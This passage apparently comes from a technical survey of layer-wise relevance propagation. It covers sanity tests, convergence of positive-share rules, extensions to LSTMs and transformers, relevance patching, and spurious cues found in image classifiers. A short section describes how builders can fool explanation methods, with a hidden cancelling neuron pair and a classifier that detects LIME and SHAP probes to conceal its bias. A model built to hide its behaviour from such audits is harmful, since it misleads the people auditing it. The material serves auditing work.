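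Maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both versions of the test. Guided backpropagation maps changed very little when the weights were random, and with shuffled labels they still marked plausible parts of the image. With gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers of an image classifier, because multiplying by the input preserves the structure of the photograph. However, the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. Comparing absolute values can therefore make a method look insensitive to randomisation when its signed map has changed completely.

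Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP only through this equivalent of its basic rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran the test on several LRP rules in *When Explanations Lie*, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For the z⁺-rule and several related methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised convolutional layers.

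They also left the network intact and changed only the class being explained. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, this had made little difference to the z⁺-maps. Over 200 images, the z⁺-maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that responded to the class.

### Why positive shares lose track of the class

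The explanation is a property of matrix products. Under the z⁺-rule, each neuron divides its relevance into fractions that are zero or positive. These fractions form one column of a matrix, and passing relevance down several layers multiplies the matrices together. Take two neurons per layer and the same matrix each time:

M = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

The first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes on 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows how much relevance reaches the first neuron when a total of 1 starts at one neuron or the other:

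| Layers passed | Start at neuron 1 | Start at neuron 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.008 |

After four layers, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started. Each layer mixes the relevance further, and because no shares are negative, later layers cannot separate the two distributions again. The columns of the product of the layers' matrices become nearly identical, so the product approaches a matrix of rank one. At rank one, the map has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its overall size or sign differs. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the difference in size.

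Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, if the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so in practice it matters how fast the patterns converge. They measured this by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and calculating the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Every method they tested reached at least 0.99 except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a rival method from Shrikumar and colleagues. With the z⁺-rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

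DeepLIFT gives good evidence for the proposed cause. It also treats positive and negative contributions separately, but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts.

The lower layer of the small network shows how the choice of rule affects the speed. Suppose the fractions from h₁ and h₂ for the input (2, 1) were repeated in every layer. A difference of 1 between two starting points would then change as follows:

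| Rule | Factor per layer | Difference after four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.33 | 3.16 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| γ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| z⁺ | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Negative shares allow the basic rule to preserve or even enlarge the difference, while a larger γ brings the γ-rule closer to the behaviour of the z⁺-rule. In trained networks, Sixt and colleagues found these effects:

| Rule | Does the map lose information from later layers? |
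|---|---|
| Basic | No, because it equals gradient × input |
| z⁺, and the w²- and bounded-input rules | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes in practice, although some shares are negative |
| αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of the basic and αβ-rules | Not in the fully connected layers, but yes in the convolutional ones |

The ε-rule with a very small constant behaves like the basic rule. For composites, the effect depends on the architecture. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers can still brighten or dim whole regions of the map. ResNet-50 averages over the whole image before its single fully connected layer. Its late convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so their overlapping patches soon mix the regions. The composite therefore did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

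Some researchers have proposed a fix that subtracts the map for competing classes from the map for the chosen class to make the difference visible. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not remove the convergence. The subtraction only magnifies any small difference that survives the backward pass.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why these maps look so good. It proves that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, rules that remove negative terms approximately reproduce the input image. The geometric argument can be illustrated in two dimensions with eight neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 45 degrees apart. If the input is (1, 0) and points along one of these vectors, only that neuron and its two neighbours are active. If each passes back the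 same positive amount, the vectors add up to (2.41, 0), which points in the same direction as the input. If the upper layer had given one neighbour a negative sign, the sum would point elsewhere.

A network that has learned nothing can therefore still produce a clean outline of the object. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a map shows which input information reaches the decision, rather than giving a score for each pixel. It is reasonable to use a z⁺-map for this purpose, but the map does not explain why one class scored highest.

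### The reply, and what survives it

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, argued in 2022 that researchers should not rank explanation methods by how much their maps change in a randomisation test. One problem lies in the measure. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which brings the factor close to zero. In this test a low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would rank near the top. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this may account for part of their success.

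Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should keep some of its features when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers are unchanged. If those lower layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a correct map should still leave it blank. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, its LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake mostly blank.

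Strong activations tend to stay influential too. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons have random weights with a mean of zero, and activations are ten times as high in one group as in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%. The map should therefore keep marking the places where the strong activations occur.

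Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. The class scores before and after were still strongly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance had passed through the skip connection. A completely different map would have misrepresented a network that still behaved much as before.

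The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combines two objects in one image and trains networks to label one or the other. The maps then highlight the object that determines the label and differ visibly from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation passes this version of the test. When an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, so the maps differ little.

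These arguments against using SSIM to rank methods are convincing. They also help to explain why the tests disagree so much. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests but comes last in CLEVR-XAI, while guided backpropagation fails them and does reasonably well there. Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check, because something is wrong with a method if randomising the weights has no effect on its map.

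The reply does not undermine the rank-one result, because the proof involves no random weights and the measurements with random starting vectors leave the network and its activations unchanged. The nearly identical maps for different classes also come from an unmodified network. Unchanged lower layers may explain why two such maps are similar, but a map that barely changes with the class cannot explain the choice of class.

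Arras and colleagues reply differently. They suggest that convergence may become important only in much deeper networks, because the z⁺-rule worked best in their 12-layer network and its maps followed the question. But the two findings are compatible at any depth. The theorem concerns the relevance that enters at the top, while the fractions in each matrix come from the forward pass. In CLEVR-XAI, the question enters the network during that pass and changes the activations, so a z⁺-map can follow the question even if it has lost all information about which answer is being explained. In an ordinary classifier, explaining "cat" instead of "dog" changes only the starting point of the backward pass, and this is the information that disappears.

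A z⁺-map is thus better evidence of what activated a network than of why it preferred one class to another. To investigate the preference, one can compute a map for each class and check whether the two differ, which takes one more backward pass. A later section covers the separate questions about randomisation that the argmax rule raises for game-playing agents.

### Maps altered on purpose

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the map's reader. Sarpong and Commey list deliberate manipulation among the established failures of attribution methods, and report that attackers can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. Some attacks slightly alter the input. Others alter the network, such as one mentioned by Sixt and colleagues that controls Grad-CAM's maps through a small change to the architecture.

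LRP is vulnerable to the second kind of attack. Suppose a small network computes y = ReLU(x₁), so x₂ has no effect on the output. An attacker adds two neurons that each compute ReLU(x₂) and gives them output weights of 8 and −8. Their contributions always cancel, so the network's outputs don't change. For the input (2, 1), the score is still 2. The basic rule correctly assigns a relevance of 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the score in the ratio 2 to 8, so x₁ receives 0.4 and x₂ receives 1.6. Larger output weights would move almost all the relevance to x₂.

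Using the basic rule in the top layer would defeat this trick, but the attacker could hide the cancelling pair further down, where composites often use rules that favour positive contributions. The basic rule is also vulnerable because it follows the gradient. An attacker who can alter the image may be able to push it past a point where a ReLU switches on or off, which would change the map while barely changing the score. The z⁺-rule's stability under faint noise is an advantage against such an attack, although Gibaru and Nyiri measured it with random noise, not noise chosen to do the most damage.

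Altering the input can expose the cancelling pair, since the score stays at 2 whatever the value of x₂. But even this check can fail if the network's builder expects it. Sixt and colleagues cite a biased classifier designed to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP, two methods that alter inputs. Such a classifier can detect the unnatural inputs and give harmless answers to them, while remaining biased on ordinary ones. This gives auditors a practical reason, as well as the statistical one, to use alterations that look like real data.

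## Extending the method to memory cells and transformers

The rules covered so far divide the relevance of a weighted sum among its terms. Memory cells and attention layers, which are common in networks that process text, also multiply activations together, and a product has no separate terms to divide the relevance among.

Take p = g · s with g = 0.5 and s = 4, and suppose that p has a relevance of 2. Researchers have used several divisions:

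| Division | to g | to s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to s | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In proportion to the values | 0.22 | 1.78 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first three rules all conserve relevance, so we cannot use conservation to choose between them. Removing one factor at a time doesn't help either, because setting either g or s to zero makes the product zero. Gradient × input counts the product once for each factor, so it does not conserve relevance.

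### Memory cells

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some numbers over to the next step. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, memory cells hold these numbers. At step t, a cell computes

c_t = i_t · z_t + f_t · c_(t−1)

where z_t is the new signal and c_(t−1) the old content. The gates i_t and f_t lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the signal enters the cell and how much of the old content stays. A third gate scales the cell's output.

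In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) defend a rule from 2017 that, when a gate multiplies a signal, gives all of the product's relevance to the signal. They argue intuitively that gates control the flow of information but are not meant to be information themselves. They also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. The signal usually comes from a hyperbolic tangent, which is zero at zero, and the gate from a sigmoid, which is never zero. The product is therefore zero only when the signal is zero, so the nearest root point has the same gate value.

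This derivation is only approximate because the hyperbolic tangent flattens out. If the signal neuron's sum is 2, the linear term is 2 but the hyperbolic tangent is 0.96, so the linear term is about twice what it should account for. With a ReLU, both would be 2. If both factors came from sigmoids, the product would have no root point, and the argument would not apply.

Under this rule, a signal from many steps back receives relevance in proportion to how much of it the forget gates f have kept. If the gates stay at 0.9, 12% of the signal remains after 20 steps. For an existing network, this decline is accurate, since the cell has lost most of the old signal. Arras and colleagues treat the decline as a problem, however, and one of their redesigned cells fixes the forget gate at 1. *RUDDER* (2018), which presents a reward-redistribution method covered in a later section, uses a similar cell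 that never forgets.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman et al., 2019) tested the rules on 50 tiny LSTMs that had learned to subtract the second of two numbers in a sequence from the first and ignore the other items. The first number's relevance should rise with its value, the second's should fall as its value rises, and the other items should get zero relevance.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
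|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

They also removed up to three words from film-review sentences that a larger LSTM had classified correctly, starting with the most relevant. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and one form of occlusion scores 100, the signal rule scored 97, gradient × input 66, the proportional rule 15 and the equal rule −3.

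The equal rule probably fails because the forget gate multiplies the memory at every step. Each time, the rule assigns half the relevance to the gate and passes the other half back through the memory, so only about a thousandth remains after ten steps.

The subtraction task favours the signal rule in one respect. Arras and colleagues left out explicit markers for the two numbers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker deserves. A marker might affect the answer mainly through the gates, in which case giving the gates no relevance, as the rule does, would be most doubtful. However, the rule does assign relevance to some words that modify others. In phrases such as "not good", the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, and the positive word received −1.4.

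### Treating attention as constant

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from other tokens:

O = A · V, with A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

The attention layer computes the queries Q, keys K and values V as weighted sums of the token vectors. It compares each query with the keys, each of length d, to produce a score for every token. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights A, which add up to 1, and the output O is the average of the values weighted by A. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

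LRP was applied to transformers as early as 2019, when *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used it to measure the relevance of attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues identified where gradient × input breaks conservation in these networks.

Layer normalisation loses the most relevance. It turns any pair of inputs whose first number is larger, such as (3, 1), into (1, −1). Small changes to the inputs have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and both inputs get zero relevance. In general, the fraction of relevance that remains is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance is left.

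Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant. Suppose the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 are normalised to y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, and the score is 2y₁ + y₂ = 1. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the score becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, which again add up to the score.

In attention layers, gradient × input can overstate or understate a head's relevance if the scores correlate with the vectors they select. This is likely, because the layer computes both from the same tokens. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the attention weights as constants too. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, to which the basic rule applies:

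R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i p_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ p_i′j) · R(y_j)

Here p_ij is the weight that output token j gives to input token i. As in the LSTM rule, the gating factor receives no relevance. A programmer only has to stop the gradient at the attention weights and standard deviations, then compute gradient × input as usual. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, the fully connected layers between them.

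Such a map can show which tokens supplied information, but not why the network attended to them. If a question affects the answer mainly by directing attention to part of a text, the map may give the question too little relevance.

### AttnLRP: passing relevance through attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also passes relevance back to the queries and keys. Suppose a token's attention scores for two other tokens are 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If those two tokens have values of 4 and 1, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. Suppose the output's relevance is also 3.25.

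AttnLRP first divides the relevance between the two products, 3 and 0.25, using the ε-rule with a very small constant. It then splits each product's share equally between its factors. For the attention weights, this gives

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε)

so the first weight and its value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and its value get 0.125 each. Shapley values also divide a product equally if the reference is zero, because neither factor produces anything without the other.

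The next step passes relevance through the softmax:

R(x_i) = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

where x_i is a score and s_i the resulting attention weight. The first score receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.625) = 0.31, and the second receives 0. The other 1.32 goes no further. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by comparing it to a bias: when all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/N, so part of the weight does not come from the scores.

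Some earlier variants forced the softmax to pass on all the relevance it received. This can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step divides by a number close to zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, these variants produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

The softmax rule also has a weakness, because the way it divides relevance between the scores depends on their zero point, which is arbitrary, as it is for class scores. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the total relevance unchanged, but it changes the scores' shares from 0.31 and 0 to 0.59 and −0.28.

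AttnLRP handles layer normalisation the same way as Ali and colleagues, and derives the rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. Expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance, so the result again depends on the choice of reference point.

To test faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They plotted the model's confidence for each order and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area indicates a more faithful explanation. For question answering, they counted how often the token ranked most relevant lay within the correct answer.

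| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet (area) | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Ali and colleagues, ε-rule | 2.53 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ali and colleagues, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
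| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On the vision transformer, most of the gain comes from using the γ-rule in the linear layers, and the new treatment of attention adds only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. The new rules help far more on Mixtral, which uses additional softmax functions and multiplications to combine specialised subnetworks. The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which the researchers acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

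The equal split did badly in LSTMs but is part of the best method here. This may be because a transformer's skip connections let much of the relevance bypass the products, while an LSTM's memory has to pass through a forget gate at every step.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons, which lets researchers test them directly. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the neurons affected the output.

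*Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap in existing LRP methods, which ignore the positional encoding that transformers need to represent the order of tokens. This omission violates conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Each new architecture used to require new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning libraries already record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards, so it works on any architecture built from supported operations without architecture-specific code.

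The graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. For c = a + b, both gradients are 1, so the library doesn't store a or b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the division. Skip connections can make two parts of the calculation depend on each other's results, in which case the program searches ahead of the normal order. The running time still grows at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass.

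With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio, or 99.92%. Of the 25 missing, 24 were in Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention. Coverage means only that a rule exists, and Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models:

| Model | Measure | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Area between curves | 1.77 | 1.69 (Zennit, an LRP library) |
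| Vision transformer | Area between curves | 1.46 | 1.46 (AttnLRP) |
| RoBERTa-large | Top token in the model's own answer | 97.47% | – |
| Flan-T5-large | Top token in the model's own answer | 98.64% | – |

On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP computed 9.7 maps per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. For the two language models, the abstract gives lower figures, 93.70% and 95.06%, which compare the top token with the correct answer. The model's own answer is a better standard for judging an explanation, because the model may be wrong.

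For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest a general rule that divides relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size. The drawback is that a term that lowered the sum gets a positive share, as described earlier for linear scores.

### Finding components inside a language model

Activation patching directly measures which components of a language model produce a behaviour. For example, the prompt "Then, Tom and Ann went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Ann". The researcher runs this prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt in which the names swap roles, and records how the model's scores for the two names change. Each component needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

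Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ρ

where ρ is the component's relevance divided by its activation. This method, relevance patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

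In the earlier two-input normalisation example, replacing the input (3, 1) with (1, 3) changes the score 2y₁ + y₂ from 1 to −1. Attribution patching predicts no change because the gradient is zero. Relevance patching uses the LRP coefficients, 0.5 and −0.5, and correctly predicts a change of −2. But replacing (3, 1) with (6, 2) leaves the score at 1, while relevance patching predicts a rise of 1. The method treats the standard deviation as constant, so it is accurate only if the replacement has a similar standard deviation.

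Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The table gives the correlations for attribution patching first, then relevance patching. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
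| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| Feed-forward outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three kinds of component. This is stronger evidence than most tests of relevance maps provide, because the scores are compared with the measured effect of an intervention, and the replacement activations come from a natural prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated normalisation factors as constants, used the basic rule in linear layers, and divided products equally in the feed-forward gates of the Qwen2 and Gemma models. They used no special rules for attention, so the gain did not come from such rules.

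The correlations are much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the near-perfect results on GPT-2 may not extend to today's much larger models. Relevance patching also needs a suitable second prompt and a single-token output. In a separate experiment on subject–verb agreement in a small model, it found groups of internal features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

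### Language-model work in 2026

Several 2026 papers use relevance as one part of a larger procedure. *CRANE* scores individual neurons in multilingual models to find those tied to particular languages. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* extends AttnLRP from activations to the model's parameters and uses the scores to guide fine-tuning. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses token relevance during inference to reduce false statements by models that process text and other kinds of input.

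*CRANE* and the work on hallucinations both describe the total relevance as constant from layer to layer. With AttnLRP's softmax rule, this is true only if the total includes the relevance that the softmax absorbs, which was 1.32 out of 3.25 in the example above. A procedure that compares relevance across layers should account for this loss.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies language models' failures on realistic benchmarks and traces how relevance flows between hidden states. A single backward pass gives each state's relevance, but not how much of it came from each state in the layer above. That requires a separate backward calculation for every state, so the method processes many states together and drops those with little relevance.

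*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) suggests using AttnLRP to find which parts of a natural-language message between agents influenced the recipient's prediction. The paper proposes this as a direction for research and reports no experiments.

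## What relevance maps showed about image classifiers

A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gets right answers from a cue that only happens to accompany them in the data. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose this behaviour, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue. A relevance map may expose it by marking a part of the image that should have no bearing on the answer. The map only gives grounds for suspicion, and confirming it requires changing the cue and checking whether the output changes.

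### The source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that may each contain several of 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector model, which is related to the bag-of-words models described earlier and used a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns with a linear classifier on top. The other was a deep convolutional network trained first on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs.

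The two models were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which is 100% if every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network. The deep network was clearly better over all 20 classes, with 72.12% against 59.99%, but there was no sign of a problem in the horse scores.

In one horse photograph, the deep network's relevance fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's was concentrated in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing these tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the dataset and found similar ones at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online collection of horse pictures.

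Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion with two alterations. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's score hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly detected no horse in this picture, but classified it as a horse after they added the tag. The meadow may have contributed, since horses often stand on grass, so the test doesn't show that the model would classify any picture with the tag as a horse.

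Across the test set, the Fisher vector model also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the deep network did about equally well on both. This comparison covers many more pictures than the tests on altered pictures do, but it is weaker evidence that the tag caused the difference, because the tagged photographs come from one collection and may resemble one another in other ways.

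A comparison of this kind can mislead. According to the maps, only the Fisher vector model relied on hurdles, although both classifiers did better on photographs that contained one. The deep network's relevance fell on the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that neither the hurdle nor the tall, narrow shape of a horse in mid-jump was the reason for the network's answer. Removing the hurdles from the photographs would test this interpretation.

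The evidence that the deep network recognised horses properly is less complete than the evidence that the other classifier didn't. The network's stable score shows that it didn't need the tag, but not that it used the horse. The paper's evidence that it used the horse comes from maps made with the αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) in every layer, and such maps tend to mark similar areas whichever class is being explained.

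The Fisher vector model also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and boats below the horizon received negative relevance because they hid the water. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the deep network did not rely on such cues. The Fisher vector model represents different areas of the image separately, so it can easily learn to rely on whatever often appears at the bottom. The deep network had already learned related classes from ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, so its existing filters may have made the tag unnecessary for recognising horses.

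### Sorting thousands of maps

People found the source tag by examining maps one at a time, which is slow and depends on picking the right images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole class into groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
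3. Measure which maps resemble one another. In their version, the similarity w_ij is 1 if either map is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise, with k set to the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities.
5. Divide the maps into clusters and inspect examples from each.

The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian:

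L = D − W

W contains the similarities between maps, and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps fall into groups with no links between them, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some of these eigenvalues rise slightly above zero. The number of clusters is then the number of small eigenvalues before a jump, called the eigengap.

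Suppose there are four maps, and similarities can take any value from 0 to 1. Maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do maps 3 and 4. Maps 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.095 is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), and its signs separate maps 1 and 2 from maps 3 and 4. If all four maps had a similarity of 1 with one another, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, which indicates a single cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

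For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth, and the maps fell into four clusters:

- relevance on a horse and its rider
- relevance on the source tag in upright photographs
- relevance on the source tag in wide photographs
- relevance on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves and on the deep network's maps. In both cases, the largest jump between eigenvalues came after the first, so grouping the pictures by appearance would have missed the tag. The four clusters reflect how one model classified the pictures, which is why SpRAy sorts relevance maps.

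A person has to look at the clusters to judge which are suspicious, because maps that mark the horse and rider form just as distinct a cluster as maps that mark the tag do.

### The borders of aeroplane photographs

SpRAy also found that the deep network used the padding around aeroplane photographs as an unwanted cue. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this usually adds smooth blue strips above and below the photograph. The researchers had already inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy's eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained maps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders.

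The researchers replaced the repeated pixels at the borders with other fillings to test whether the borders affected the score. Every replacement lowered the average "aeroplane" score on aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most and a uniform sky blue least. Noise also removed the relevance from the borders, while the middle of the maps stayed almost the same.

The drop in score with a noisy border is hard to interpret on its own, because the noise makes the whole picture unlike anything in the network's training data. Photographs without aeroplanes give better evidence. Adding sky-blue borders to them raised the "aeroplane" score, while mirrored borders, noise and cropping lowered it. Uniform borders had a larger effect above and below the picture than at its sides. This matches the maps and makes it unlikely that the network was only reacting to unfamiliar input.

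The borders contributed less to the network's answers than the source tag did to the Fisher vector model's. Most of the relevance for the aeroplane class lay on the aeroplanes themselves, and Lapuschkin and colleagues judged that the network did not depend mainly on the borders. They still expected a camera using this network to give false alarms when pointed at an empty sky.

### What the network saw, as well as where

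The tag and the borders were easy to identify because each occupied its own part of the picture. Other maps are more ambiguous. If relevance falls on a bird's head, the network may have used the colour of a stripe, the shape of the eye, or both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues address this by following relevance through selected parts of the network in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022).

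Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts like an ordinary backward pass. At a chosen hidden layer, it keeps the relevance of one or more channels and sets the rest to zero, then continues down to the pixels. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. With the basic rule, the messages become

R_(i←j) = m_j · (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where m_j is 1 for the selected neurons and 0 for the others in that layer.

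In the small network with the input (2, 1), keeping only h₁ gives the inputs shares of 4 and −2, and keeping only h₂ gives them 2 and 1. Adding the two partial maps gives the full map, 6 and −1. The shares within each partial map sum to the relevance of its hidden neuron, 2 for h₁ and 3 for h₂, so CRP also measures how much each channel contributed to the score.

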